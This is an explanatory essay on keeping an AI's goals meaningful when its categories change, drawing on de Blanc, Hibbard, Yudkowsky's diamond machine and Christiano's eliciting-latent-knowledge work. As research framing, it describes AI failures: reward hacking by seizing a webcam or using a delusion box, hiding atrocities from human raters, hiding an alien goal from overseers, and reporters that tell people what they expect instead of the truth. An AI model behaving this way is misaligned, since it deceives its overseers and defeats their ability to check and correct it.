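# Keeping AI value concepts stable when scientific categories are redrawn

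## What happens to a value when its category is redrawn

An artificial agent uses categories such as "diamond", "person" or "endangered species" to pick out the things its goal concerns. An agent that learns will revise its categories, as scientists do. AI researchers use the term "ontology identification problem" for the question of what should then happen to the goal. Biologists, conservation lawyers and philosophers of science have dealt with versions of this problem for much longer.

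Suppose a government puts an AI system in charge of protecting a species of frog. About 10,000 of the frogs live in lowland marshes and 300 live around a group of mountain lakes. Some years later, biologists compare the frogs' genes and mating calls and divide the species in two. The lowland frogs keep the old name and the mountain frogs get a new one. The frogs themselves haven't changed, but the instruction to protect the species can now be read in several ways. The system could go on protecting all 10,300 frogs. It could protect only the lowland frogs, because they still have the name used in its instructions. Or it could protect the two groups as separate species. The mountain frogs, which used to count as 3 percent of a safe population, would then be a species close to extinction.

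These readings can lead to opposite actions. Suppose the system can afford one of two plans. Under plan A, all the money goes to the marshes, and the lowland frogs have a 99 percent chance of lasting the century while the mountain frogs have 10 percent. Under plan B, the money is divided, and the chances are 90 percent for the lowland frogs and 80 percent for the mountain frogs. If the goal is that frogs of the old, undivided species survive somewhere, plan A is slightly better, at 99.1 percent against 98 (treating the two populations' fates as independent). If the goal is that both new species survive, plan B is much better, at 72 percent against about 10.

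### Models, categories and utility

A world-model is an agent's internal picture of what exists and how it behaves, which the agent uses to predict and plan. The world-model's ontology is the set of categories and variables it draws on. Philosophers use "ontology" for the study of what exists, but this section uses it as computer scientists do, for the way a particular system represents the world (Pärnpuu, 2016, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*).

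Older theorems, such as Leonard Savage's from 1954, are weak evidence that every capable agent has a world-model. They show only that an agent whose choices obey certain axioms behaves as if it had one, and a theorist can also fit a world-model to an agent that acts at random. *General agents contain world models* (2025) aims to show more. It recovers the true workings of the environment from the agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, and concludes that a sufficiently general agent must have learned them.

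A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. For each action, the agent averages the numbers of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and then picks the action with the highest average. The percentages for plans A and B are such averages, with 1 for survival and 0 for extinction.

A value concept is a category in an agent's world-model to which the agent's preferences attach. Its extension is the set of things it applies to. When the biologists divided the frogs, the extension of the old name shrank from 10,300 animals to 10,000. An agent is in an ontological crisis when a change in its ontology leaves its goal no longer well defined, a term de Blanc introduced in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). Rebinding means attaching the old value to categories in the new ontology. The term comes from *ontology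 identification*, a reference article from AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's Arbital project.

Suppose the system lets the mountain lakes dry up. It may have learned a new fact about the frogs, for instance that the mountain population carries a fungus deadly to the other one, while its goal and categories stayed the same. It may have adopted the biologists' new boundary, so that the mountain frogs no longer count as members of the protected species. Or it may have stopped caring about frogs because someone rewrote its utility function to favour income from timber. An observer who sees only the dry lakes cannot tell which of these happened. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues more generally in *The Pointers Problem* that even a perfectly rational agent acts on its estimates of the world, so its behaviour leaves much about its values uncertain.

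Moving a category's boundary can also be hard to separate from changing what one cares about. *Ontology identification* gives the example of people who are used to valuing whole human minds, learn that minds consist of parts, and then meet a chimpanzee, which has some of the parts (empathy, means-end reasoning) but lacks others (recursive language, a large frontal cortex). Redefining "person" in terms of those parts settles whether a chimpanzee is one, which no further fact about chimpanzee brains would do. The article therefore suggests splitting the problem into a formal part that carries the clear cases over to the new ontology and a separate part that finds and decides the edge cases.

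### Goals defined on sensory input

Designers could try to avoid this problem by keeping categories out of the goal. The format of an agent's inputs stays the same when its theories change. A camera produces the same grid of pixels whether the software behind it recognises one species of frog or two. De Blanc notes that a utility function defined entirely on percepts, the agent's raw inputs, never needs translating. The standard example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. It weighs every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to its inputs and maximises a reward signal included in those inputs.

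Such an agent has preferences about its inputs, and frogs matter to it only as one way of producing them. De Blanc objects that builders care about changes in the environment, while a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may find it easier to manipulate the signal than to make the changes. In the example from *ontology identification*, an AIXI that wants pictures of diamonds will arrange for something to seize its webcam and show it pictures of diamonds. Similarly, a frog-protecting system rewarded through monitoring cameras could get high reward from recordings of frogs.

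Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gives a more formal version of this worry, taken from Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, who imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent replace its own observations with any others it likes. Let rewards run from 0 to 1, let p be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let r be the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least p, because a working box delivers the maximum reward every time. Leaving it alone is worth at most rp + (1 − p). The agent therefore prefers the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.8, that happens when the agent is about 83 percent sure the box exists, and it can become as close to certain as it likes by exploring. The incentive is clear, though Hibbard notes that these arguments fall short of complete proofs.

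Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI so that it can assign utility to whole histories of actions and percepts, which allows many more goals than rewards alone. In principle, a designer could then assign high utility to histories that indicate living frogs. But identifying those histories requires a model that includes frogs.

Hibbard's own remedy accepts this. His agent first infers a model of its environment and then computes utility from the model's state, averaging over the possible states where it is unsure. He compares this to his concern for his dogs, who are out of sight but, he is confident, resting in the kitchen. He wants them to be well, whatever he sees. An agent built this way has a reason to avoid the delusion box, because false observations would spoil its model of what it cares about. Hibbard demonstrates the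 idea on two small examples but does not prove it for agents in general.

But the remedy brings back the original problem. The designer writes the goal before the agent has learned its model, so the goal has to begin as a specification (a description, some images, a table of figures) that the agent later matches to some structure in the model. Hibbard acknowledges that the specification may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching, but he does not expect this to defeat agents built for the physical world. A different difficulty, as with the frogs, is that the specification may match two structures.

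### Five ways a category can change

Researchers have no settled list of the ways a category can change. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a June 2026 essay on the mathematics of concepts, says the field still lacks a good typology and enough carefully worked examples. The nearest thing to a typology for agents' goals is Pärnpuu's thesis, which argues that the ontology identification problem is several problems. Pärnpuu separates changes in the level of detail, as when physicists discovered that atoms have parts, from changes of context, as when a pointing finger is harmless in one country and an insult in another. He treats goals whose object turns out not to exist as a special case.

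A division by what happens to the boundary is more useful for following a value from one ontology to the next:

- A category is refined into parts, as when biologists divide the frogs into a lowland and a mountain species.
- It merges with another, as when two protected frogs turn out to be the males and females of one species.
- Its boundary moves across old lines, as when biologists stop sorting frogs by colour and sort them by ancestry, and each new species takes in animals from two old ones.
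- It extends to new things, as when a law about "letters" comes to cover email.
- People abandon it, as when someone who has set out to find his sister learns that he never had one.

Refinement does the least damage because the agent can recover the old category by combining its parts. After a merger, the agent may be unable to draw a distinction that its goal relied on. When a boundary moves across old lines, no combination of the new categories matches the old one, so the agent has to look at individual animals to reconstruct it. An extension raises the chimpanzee question of whether the new members deserve the treatment the old ones received. Abandonment may leave the goal with no object. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy and wouldn't be satisfied with merely believing that they are.

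### Five policies for an agent

An agent can freeze the old category. The frog system would keep protecting all 10,300 animals, whatever biologists now call them. Its designers would know what they had asked for, and no later discovery could change it without their knowledge. But the old category may rest on a mistake, in which case the agent would keep serving something that has no place in a better model of the world.

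A value can follow the new scientific category, so that the agent works with the best available knowledge and uses the same terms as the experts around it. But *What's a good ontology?* (2015) describes how people who build models choose categories for accuracy and simplicity. A category can be both accurate and simple and still divide something that people valued.

That danger grows if the agent does its own science. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* describes a pessimistic scenario in which an AI's internal ontology cannot faithfully represent human concepts. Such an AI might sincerely want to keep "humans" around, but replace people with something that fits its own conception of humans equally well and takes fewer resources to maintain. *What's a good ontology?* offers a partial check. Before adopting a new concept, an agent can predict what it would do differently afterwards and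 judge the results by its present values, though this helps only while those values still apply to the results.

Wentworth describes a dilemma for an AI choosing between the human's model and its own, better one. If it uses the human's model, it may predict badly, but if it uses its own, the things the human values may not be defined in that model.

Translation through an explicit map is an attempt to avoid the dilemma. The agent predicts with the new ontology, and the map converts each new situation into the terms of the old one so that the old utility function can score it. People can inspect the map and test it before the agent acts. But more than one map may fit the evidence, and a map can preserve only the distinctions that the old ontology already made. The original frog instructions did not specify how much the mountain population mattered on its own, and translating them will not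 supply that information.

Another policy is to return to the purpose that the category served. Pärnpuu gives the example of a devout Christian who loses her faith but keeps helping the poor, now out of common decency. Returning to the purpose lets an agent deal sensibly with cases that nobody foresaw when writing its instructions. It is also risky, because people seldom record their purposes and often have several. If the government wanted to preserve genetic variety, the system should protect both new species. If it wanted fewer mosquitoes in the marshes, protecting the lowland frogs is enough, and a system with enough latitude might decide that insecticide would also serve the purpose.

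Finally, the agent can ask people. This leaves the decision with those whose values are at stake, which is a large advantage when the facts do not settle how to rebind a value. But people can judge only what they notice. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person marks down the worlds where mass graves appear in the news but misses those where the killing went unreported, so the AI learns to keep atrocities out of the news. *Ontology identification* raises the further problem of a regress, because "programmer" is also a category in the agent's world-model. A change in ontology that leaves the agent unsure what counts as a frog could also leave it unsure whom to ask.

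## A robot whose corridor is longer than it believed

De Blanc's 2011 paper gives a small example of translation by an explicit map. A robot believes it is in a corridor of four squares, and its goal is to stand on the rightmost square. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. Its utility function covers only the four squares in its old model, so the robot cannot plan until it has a new function. Most people would send it to the right end of the longer corridor. De Blanc wanted a procedure that would reach this answer from the two models alone, without anyone telling the robot which new square corresponds to which old one.

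### The two models and the map

De Blanc works with finite state models, which have a finite number of states that the agent cannot observe directly. At each step the agent acts, and the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. The agent then receives a sensor reading, whose probabilities depend only on the new state. The possible actions and readings belong to the agent's body and stay the same when its model changes.

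A model with n states, m actions and s readings consists of one transition matrix for each action and a single output matrix. Column j of the n × n transition matrix Tˣ gives the probability of each next state after action x in state j. Column j of the s × n output matrix A gives the probability of each reading in state j.

In the corridor, the hidden states are the squares and the actions are "left" and "right". A robot that pushes against an end wall stays where it is. Moving right from the second of four squares always leads to the third, so the second column of the transition matrix for "right" is (0, 0, 1, 0). The sensor reads "left end", "right end" or "neither", so the middle squares all look alike and the robot can tell them apart only by counting its moves to an end.

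To carry the goal across, de Blanc uses a map φ from new states to old ones. The map sends each new state to a probability distribution over old states, so a new state can correspond partly to one old state and partly to another. The utility of new state j is then the average of the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities:

U′(j) = Σᵢ U(i) φ(i, j)

De Blanc writes this as U∘φ, which means applying φ first and then U.

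### Choosing between maps

Any table of probabilities would give the robot some utility function, so de Blanc needs a standard for a good map. He wants φ to depend on the structure of the two models and not on the labels of their states. If the models are isomorphic, meaning there is a one-to-one pairing of their states under which they behave identically, φ should be such a pairing. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should be close to such a pairing. He expects the old and new models to resemble each other because both describe the same world.

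His measure of resemblance starts from bisimulation, which *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) traces to work by Milner and Park around 1980 on concurrent computer processes. Roughly, two systems are bisimilar if each can simulate the other. De Blanc adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones. Despite the notation, φ⁻¹ need not undo φ exactly. One can then predict the result of an action in the new model by translating the starting state into the old model with φ, using the old model to predict what the action does, and translating the result back with φ⁻¹. This should agree with the new model's own prediction, so φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ, where subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new. The same should hold when the new model simulates the old one. The sensor readings should match too, with A₀φ close to A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ close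 to A₀.

De Blanc measures closeness by Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution P and an approximation Q, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ P(i) log [P(i) / Q(i)]

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal, and it grows as Q gives less probability to outcomes that are likely under P. Every move in the corridor has one certain result. For a single move the formula therefore reduces to log(1/q), where q is the probability that the detour gives to the square where the robot really ends up. With logarithms to base 2, q = 1 costs nothing and q = ½ costs one bit. If q is 0, the cost is infinite. De Blanc adds up the divergences of all the columns and looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise the total:

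Σₓ D(T₁ˣ‖φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁‖A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ‖φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀‖A₁φ⁻¹)

The printed formula has an extra factor in each of the two output terms, so the matrix sizes don't match. The version here follows the paper's prose.

### What the program found

De Blanc's program used hill-climbing, which starts from random maps and keeps making small changes that lower the total. Such a search can stop at a map that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere, and the program found several of these. The best of ten runs produced this φ:

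| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The original goal gives 1 to the fourth old square and 0 to the others. Its translation gives 1 to the fifth new square and 0 to the others, so the robot goes to the right end, as it should.

This case is easy, however, because only one square in each model produces the "right end" reading. A map that matched the new right end with any other old square would incur a large penalty in the output terms. A robot whose goal was to receive that reading would have gone to the same place without any translation.

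The middle squares fit less well. The fitted φ⁻¹ sends the second old square to the second new square with probability 0.715 and to the third with probability 0.270. Some spreading is unavoidable, because a φ⁻¹ that never led to the third new square would give probability zero to something that does happen, which would make the fitting error infinite. The detour's predictions are still poor. If the robot steps left from the fourth new square to the third, the detour translates its starting point as the third old square, moves it to the second, and translates the result back. This gives 27 percent to the third new square, where the robot is, and about 72 percent to the second.

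De Blanc observes that going from one ontology to the other and back nearly recovers the initial information, which is a fair description for the old squares. A round trip from the second or third old square ends where it began with a probability of about 0.85, and a round trip from either end square always does. (In the matrix φφ⁻¹, the paper prints 0.137 for an entry that works out to 0.001.) But a round trip from the third new square ends there only 28 percent of the time, less often than it ends on either neighbour, because the old ontology has only four squares to represent the new one's five.

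### A goal in the middle of the corridor

The blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) complains that writers on this subject usually choose examples where it is moderately obvious what people would want. The right end of the corridor is such an example. The case would be harder if the robot had valued the third of the four squares instead. De Blanc does not work out this case, but under his fitted map the five new squares would have values of 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0. The robot would therefore go to the fourth square and treat the third as about half as good.

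Whether that is right depends on why the designers valued the old third square, which was two steps from the left wall and one step from the right. No square in the longer corridor is both. If they wanted the robot beside a power socket two steps from the left wall, it should stand on the new third square, and the translated goal sends it to the wrong place. If they wanted it one step from a door at the right end, the fourth square is correct. Both purposes produce the same original utility function, so they also produce the same translation.

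The value of 0.496 is also odd. The calculation treats the new third square as if it had about an even chance of being the old third square, even though the robot may know exactly where it is and how long the corridor is. The figure comes from fitting one model's predictions to the other's, which doesn't show that standing on the new third square would achieve half of what the designers wanted.

### Structure without importance

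The total that de Blanc minimises does not include the utility function, so an error about a square that matters adds no more to the total than the same error about a square that doesn't. When rewards are involved, bisimulation usually includes a condition on them. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) defines two states as equivalent only if every action brings the same immediate reward in both and the same probabilities of moving to each class of equivalent states. De Blanc's criterion has a counterpart to the condition on movement, but it lacks one for reward.

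The omission can reverse a goal. Suppose a robot guards two sealed crates, one holding an original painting and the other a perfect copy. Its goal is to have the original in the left crate, where the original starts. The robot can leave the crates alone or exchange their contents, and its sensors give the same reading either way. If the robot's "new" model is identical to its old one, matching each state with itself gives a total mismatch of zero. Matching "original on the left" with "copy on the left" and vice versa also gives zero, because exchanging the contents turns each state into the other and the sensor readings are the same in both. With the second map, the robot would exchange the paintings.

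The missing condition is hard to add. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) builds on a distance that adds the difference between two states' rewards to a discounted difference in where their actions lead, and extends it to states from separate decision problems. This helps when both problems come with rewards, but a robot in an ontological crisis has rewards only for its old model and needs the map to supply rewards for the new one.

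The method also gives no guidance when a new model contains a distinction the old one lacked, as with the two kinds of frog. If φ maps two new states to the same old state, they receive equal utility whatever the old goal was. Because each new state's utility is a weighted average of old utilities, no new state can score above the best old state or below the worst. If the robot discovered a fire outside the corridor, the translation would have to assign it a weighted average of the corridor squares' utilities.

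De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it applies only to a certain class of ontologies and is computationally intractable for large ones. He leaves open what to do when sensors or motors are replaced, when two models use time steps of different lengths, or when a model is continuous. He also asks how people reinterpret their own values when their ontology changes, since people building agents to serve human values might need to copy the process. He tests nothing close to as complex as his opening example, in which an agent that must keep a region at a given temperature learns quantum mechanics. In 2019, *Embedded Agency* still listed ontological crises among the problems of translating between models at different levels, and added that a better model may not contain the valued objects at all.

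### Replies to de Blanc

Colthurst (2013) doubts that the robot needs to construct φ. Evidence strong enough to change a scientist's ontology usually suggests how the new terms relate to the old ones. Special relativity, for instance, came with rules for combining velocities as well as a limit on them. This is a good reason to use any available information beyond the matrices, though the robot would still have to decide what its goal becomes under the map.

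His larger objection concerns that decision. Suppose a robot wants to get as far as possible along a line with positions 0 to 9, then learns that there are 100 positions, ten for each old one. If φ simply drops the last digit, the translated utility rises only once every ten positions, and the robot has no reason to go on from position 90 to 99. Colthurst would prefer a smooth slope. A commenter on his post replies that de Blanc's φ is probabilistic, so it doesn't have to produce jumps. This is partly supported by the corridor example, where old values of 1, 2, 3 and 4 become about 1, 2, 2.5, 3 and 4. But the smoothness is a by-product of the fit, and a map that sends each new state to a single old state with certainty would still produce jumps.

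Colthurst's own proposal is to give the robot "meta-preferences", or preferences about its utility function. It might favour functions that are smooth, symmetrical or simple. Among the functions whose averages over the new states match the old values, it would then choose the one it favours most. He admits that mathematics cannot settle every such choice. For example, a robot that is cautious about risking one resource may discover another, and its old goal does not determine how cautious to be with the new one. The designers have to consider such questions in advance.

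In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, the AI theorist Vanessa Kosoy tries to avoid translation by attaching rewards to instrumental states. An instrumental state consists of the probabilities of everything the agent might observe under each course of action. Any model that makes predictions has such states, so the reward is defined in every ontology. Kosoy proves that for each reward function of this kind, some experiment gives an unbiased estimate of the reward at the moment the experiment began. The experiment may do damage, as in her example of an agent that shapes paperclips inside a closed box, where opening the shutter to look at the paperclips ruins them.

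Kosoy's rule excludes the goal about the paintings, because no observation could distinguish the original from the copy. Anyone who cares which painting is in the crate may find this unacceptable. The rule also requires that if one state is observably the same as a lottery between two others, its reward must be the average of their rewards, weighted by the lottery's probabilities. Kosoy sees no reason why de Blanc's translation would respect this. Designers who start from a goal written in one ontology still face a related problem under her approach, since many instrumental reward functions may agree with the goal in that ontology and differ elsewhere. She suggests choosing a simple one and leaves the details to future research.

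A more basic reply is that a properly specified agent would never face this crisis. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it gives to possible worlds before it has any evidence. If designers write the prior and the utility function in the same ontology, the agent never abandons that ontology, and its utility function always applies. A robot whose prior covered corridors of every length from 2 to 100, with a utility of 1 at the right end of each, would treat the fifth square as ordinary evidence. De Blanc's plan for practical use comes close to this, because he would have the programmer's goal translated into a family of ontologies before anyone switches the agent on.

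The reply is right that the goal stays defined, but the goal may still stop being useful. If the prior contained only four-square corridors and some chance of a slipping wheel, the robot would explain each extra step as a slip. Its goal would still apply to the corridor it believed in, while its behaviour in the real one became increasingly confused. If the designers make the prior wide enough to prevent this, they must choose a utility for every world it includes before they know which one is real.

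### When the translation goes wrong

In 2011, the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong informally classified the possible failures, and Pärnpuu reproduces his list. Armstrong thinks an AI that can no longer understand the world at all poses no danger, but that this is very unlikely. If the AI's utility function is scrambled so badly that its actions cannot affect the result, the danger is low. If the function is scrambled but the AI can still act on it, the danger is very high, although people may be able to notice the change. The most dangerous outcome, he thinks, is a goal that resembles the old one with a lot of noise, because the change is hard to detect. A little noise is slightly better, since some precautions may still work.

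These ratings are judgements, and the line between the scrambled and noisy cases depends on how easily people would notice a change. A capable AI with a completely alien goal might hide it, since keeping its overseers satisfied would help it pursue almost any goal. The corridor robot is a mild example of the noisy case. It should stand by the socket on the third square but stands on the fourth instead. It still moves normally and stops at a definite place, so an observer would notice the mistake only if they knew what the third square was for.

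## A diamond-making machine that learns nuclear physics

De Blanc's robot had to match four squares with five, but Yudkowsky considers a much larger change in Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*. A machine's goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, and its builders know about atoms but not about nuclei. He chose diamond because it seems to have an exact definition. Each carbon atom in a diamond is joined to four others by covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, so one can measure the amount of diamond by counting such atoms. To set other difficulties aside, he assumes that the machine has unlimited computing power, that nothing in the world interferes with its workings, and that it meets no rivals of its own kind.

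### What the builders may not know

The builders may not know what diamond is made of, a problem Yudkowsky calls an unknown substrate. Someone who defines carbon as a nucleus with six protons has to say what a proton is, and a definition in terms of quarks fails if quarks turn out to have parts. Even builders who know exactly what diamond is may have no way to find it in the machine's world-model, which he calls an unknown representation. A chemist in 1900 whose machine kept a readable list of atoms would have only the first problem, while a physicist with a complete theory and an unreadable machine would have only the second.

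The problem of representation is extreme for AIXI, the ideal agent that maximises a reward signal. Its hypotheses are computer programs that predict its inputs, and only the predictions have a known meaning. One program might predict well by simulating a universe in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves and tries to predict AIXI's next input. To count the diamonds in AIXI's surroundings, a utility function would have to find that civilisation inside the program and decode its thoughts, which would work only if the civilisation had already counted the diamonds.

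Yudkowsky expects changes in how the machine represents the world to cause trouble sooner than new physics does. A realistic machine would model an aeroplane in terms of its wings for aerodynamics and its atoms for chemistry. It would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamond long before it discovered anything beneath quarks.

### AIXI-atomic

AIXI-atomic is an imaginary variant of AIXI without the problem of representation. Its hypotheses are simulated universes of classical atoms, all in the same format. Carbon atoms are labeled with the number 6, and each atom has a list of the atoms it is bound to. The utility function counts the 6s whose lists consist of exactly four other 6s.

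A fixed rule converts the simulated light falling on the machine's webcam into predicted webcam data. The machine gives each universe a prior probability, which it raises or lowers as real data arrive. It picks the action with the highest expected utility, which here is the average amount of diamond.

At first this should work. Yudkowsky lets the builders patch the classical laws until they reproduce everything anyone has observed so far. Then the machine receives the results of experiments on nuclei. It cannot conclude that atoms have parts, because none of its hypotheses contains nuclei and evidence cannot raise a probability of zero. Its hypotheses about simple atomic universes now predict badly, so the probability moves to more complicated ones. The simplest atomic universe that fits the new data contains an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, which simulates nuclear and quantum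 physics and controls what the webcam shows.

From then on, the machine treats the carbon around it as part of a simulation. Simulated atoms are patterns in the computer's memory and do not carry the number 6, so the machine counts only diamond in the outer universe, where the computer is. It chooses whatever actions it expects to produce diamond there. Yudkowsky thinks it is not obvious what those actions would be. The machine might try to influence whoever runs the computer. It would turn the Earth into diamond only if that helped produce diamond in the outer universe.

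Strictly speaking, AIXI-atomic never has an ontological crisis, because its utility function applies to every universe it considers. But its well-defined goal is about a world that doesn't exist, like the goal of a corridor robot that attributes every extra step to a slipping wheel.

### Believing and caring

The builders could try to repair the machine by adding nuclear and quantum universes to its hypotheses. That alone would change nothing. Suppose a modified machine accepts quantum physics, but its utility function still counts only basic carbon, meaning carbon that has no parts. Every quantum universe then gets the same utility, c. Let P(Q) be the probability the machine gives to all quantum universes together and P(A) the probability it gives to all atomic ones. Let V(a) be the average amount of diamond that action a would produce if one of the atomic universes were real. The expected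 utility of action a is

P(Q) × c + P(A) × V(a)

No action changes which physics is true, so P(Q) × c is the same whatever the machine does. AIXI-atomic maximises V(a), and multiplying V(a) by a positive number doesn't change how the actions rank, so the modified machine makes the same choices as AIXI-atomic. If one action would make 50 tonnes of diamond in the outer universe and another 40, AIXI-atomic compares those amounts. A modified machine that gives atomic universes a one-in-a-million chance, with c at zero, compares 50 grams with 40 grams. Even offering the machines a bet on the physics wouldn't reveal a difference, because winnings in a quantum universe wouldn't affect either machine's choice.

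This is why Yudkowsky can describe AIXI-atomic as caring only about basic carbon, although its designers restricted its beliefs. Repairing it requires both better physics and a utility function that can identify carbon in the new physics.

### Rescuing the utility function

The builders would presumably want the machine to identify a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons and its electrons, and then keep counting. Yudkowsky describes this rebinding as common sense that nobody has a formula for. In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, he proposes that if X turns out to be made of Y, then Y should by default inherit the value of X. This default still requires someone to find Y in the machine's new model.

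Yudkowsky's main example supposes that people value warmth for its own sake, as a feature of the world and not only as a feeling. Scientists then show that heat is the disordered motion of particles. One person despairs, believing that there is no real heat, only particles that fool the nerves. Another concludes that warm water is as warm as it ever was and that warmth consists of moving particles. He thinks the second reaction is right. Physics shows that heat is not a basic part of the universe, but it does not support the value claim that only basic heat is worth having.

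As Yudkowsky acknowledges, that removes a bad reason for despair but does not prove that warmth is still valuable. A person who has lost all feeling for warmth is as consistent as one who has transferred the feeling to moving particles, so consistency is no reason to prefer one over the other. Yudkowsky argues for the transfer by appealing to people who are still confused and would probably not want to resolve their confusion by valuing nothing. AIXI-atomic has no such confusion, because its utility function gives a definite value to every universe it considers. Its builders would therefore have to put the rule in beforehand.

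It also matters what one takes X to be. Suppose people had believed that heat was a fluid, called caloric, and had valued this fluid. When they learn that it doesn't exist, they could look for the nearest substitute, perhaps electricity. Yudkowsky prefers to go back to the feeling about warmth that came before the theory and attach it to moving particles. People can do this because they still have the feeling. AIXI-atomic has only its count of objects numbered 6, which is already a theory of what carbon is, and it has no record of why its builders wanted diamonds.

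A theory that does not rest on a factual mistake is harder to deal with. Someone who believes in private property may be troubled to learn that her body constantly exchanges atoms with the air. She could adapt her theory to a world of atoms or rebuild it from her feelings about ownership and reward. Yudkowsky leaves open which she should do.

Heat is an easy case because all the warmth in the example turned out to be one thing. In a harder version, people have always valued the heat of fires and the heat of chili peppers as the same warmth, and then learn that the two are physically different. Jade is a real example, since the word covers two different minerals. By default, both kinds of heat inherit the value. But the discovery might change how people feel about peppers, and the rule does not determine when it should. Even if both keep their value, people would have to decide how many peppers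 are worth one fire, because there is no longer a single quantity to measure.

### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

The diamond machine faces a similar choice when it learns nuclear physics. Most carbon nuclei have six protons and six neutrons, but a carbon-14 nucleus has eight neutrons. Carbon-14 is heavier but forms the same kind of bonds. The builders knew nothing about neutrons, so their definition did not address the difference. The machine could redefine carbon as "nuclei with six protons", which includes carbon-14, or also require six neutrons, which excludes it. Its chemistry is a reason to include it. But carbon-14 is radioactive, and half of any amount turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years, so builders who wanted their diamonds to last might prefer to exclude it.

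Whether carbon-14 counts matters even though it is very rare in nature, because a machine that rearranges the matter of the universe doesn't have to keep to natural proportions. If carbon-14 counted and took slightly fewer resources to make, most of the machine's diamond might consist of it.

Whether a chimpanzee is a person is the same kind of question, since the facts about its mind can be as clear as a count of neutrons and still not determine the answer. People bring many considerations to that question, but a diamond machine may have nothing comparable. Yudkowsky advises asking the programmers about ambiguous cases rather than optimising a mixture of the possible readings, which is roughly what de Blanc's map did when it gave one of the middle squares a value of 0.496.

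### Christiano's objection

Yudkowsky also sketches a way to avoid fixing the physics in advance. The builders would restrict the machine's hypotheses to a language they can read, such as networks of causes and effects, that can still describe very different worlds. A separate program would then search the machine's best hypothesis for anything that fits a description of carbon, such as something made of three kinds of part, six of each, and bound to four others like it in a tetrahedron. It could also look for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. The program would run again each time the machine's model changed.

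The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Arbital's article, argued that the problem comes largely from the choice of example. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition straight into the machine's model of physics, an approach nobody expects to work for human values. A realistic machine would learn what "diamond" or "programmer" means from experience. The same process could teach it the word again under the new physics. More likely, Christiano wrote, its beliefs about what the word refers to would adjust along with its beliefs about physics. He added that the philosopher Nick Bostrom seemed to have reached the same response independently. Christiano did accept that getting an agent to care about things in the world is a real problem.

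This is a good reply to AIXI-atomic, whose builders fixed the meaning of carbon by hand. A child who learns the word "diamond" from rings still knows what it means after a physics lesson. Alex Turner takes a similar approach in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, describing how fairly simple training techniques might produce an AI that makes lots of diamonds.

But the reply assumes that the machine learned the intended concept, and Christiano's later work gives a reason to doubt that. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions. The designers add a reporter, which is supposed to use the predictor's knowledge to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. They train it on simple cases, where people are sure of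 the answer.

The designers hope to get a "direct translator". If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and checks whether it lies inside the vault. Training might instead produce a "human simulator", which takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would believe. Both give the same answers in every training case that people labelled correctly, and where the labellers made mistakes, the simulator fits better because it reproduces those mistakes. When a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is still there.

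New physics could make the wrong result more likely if training favours simple reporters. As the predictor's model goes from solid objects down to molecules, atoms and fields, the translator may need more complex rules to recover everyday objects. The simulator needs only a description of human judgement, which stays the same length. A machine that relearned "diamond" after discovering nuclei might therefore end up with "whatever people would take for a diamond", even if it had the right concept before.

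Christiano and colleagues call this example unrealistic and think deep mismatches in physics are not very likely. They worry more about AI systems whose internal models are too messy to describe as either more or less detailed than a human's. They also believe de Blanc's method is vulnerable to a similar counterexample. Learning can replace a hand-written definition, as Christiano rightly said, but a learning process can fit all its examples and still carry the wrong concept into the new ontology.

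In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano considers a way to detect the wrong concept. If a real cat is in the room, a small change moves the cat slightly, but if a hacked camera is showing a false picture of a cat, a small change may make the hacking visible. Under a direct translation, the answer is that the camera is hacked both before and after the change. The human simulator's answer jumps from "there is a cat" to "someone has hacked the camera" as soon as a person could notice. Christiano finds the idea appealing but hasn't been able to make it work, because it is hard to learn what counts as a small change in the machine's own model.

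Another approach is to identify an object by the reason its signs occur together. Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A glider is a pattern of five "on" cells that moves diagonally across the grid. In the example, scientists who don't know the rules see only two sensors' readings. Each sensor, A and B, fires on 0.1 percent of time steps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001 percent of time steps. This actually happens on 0.01 percent, a hundred times as often.

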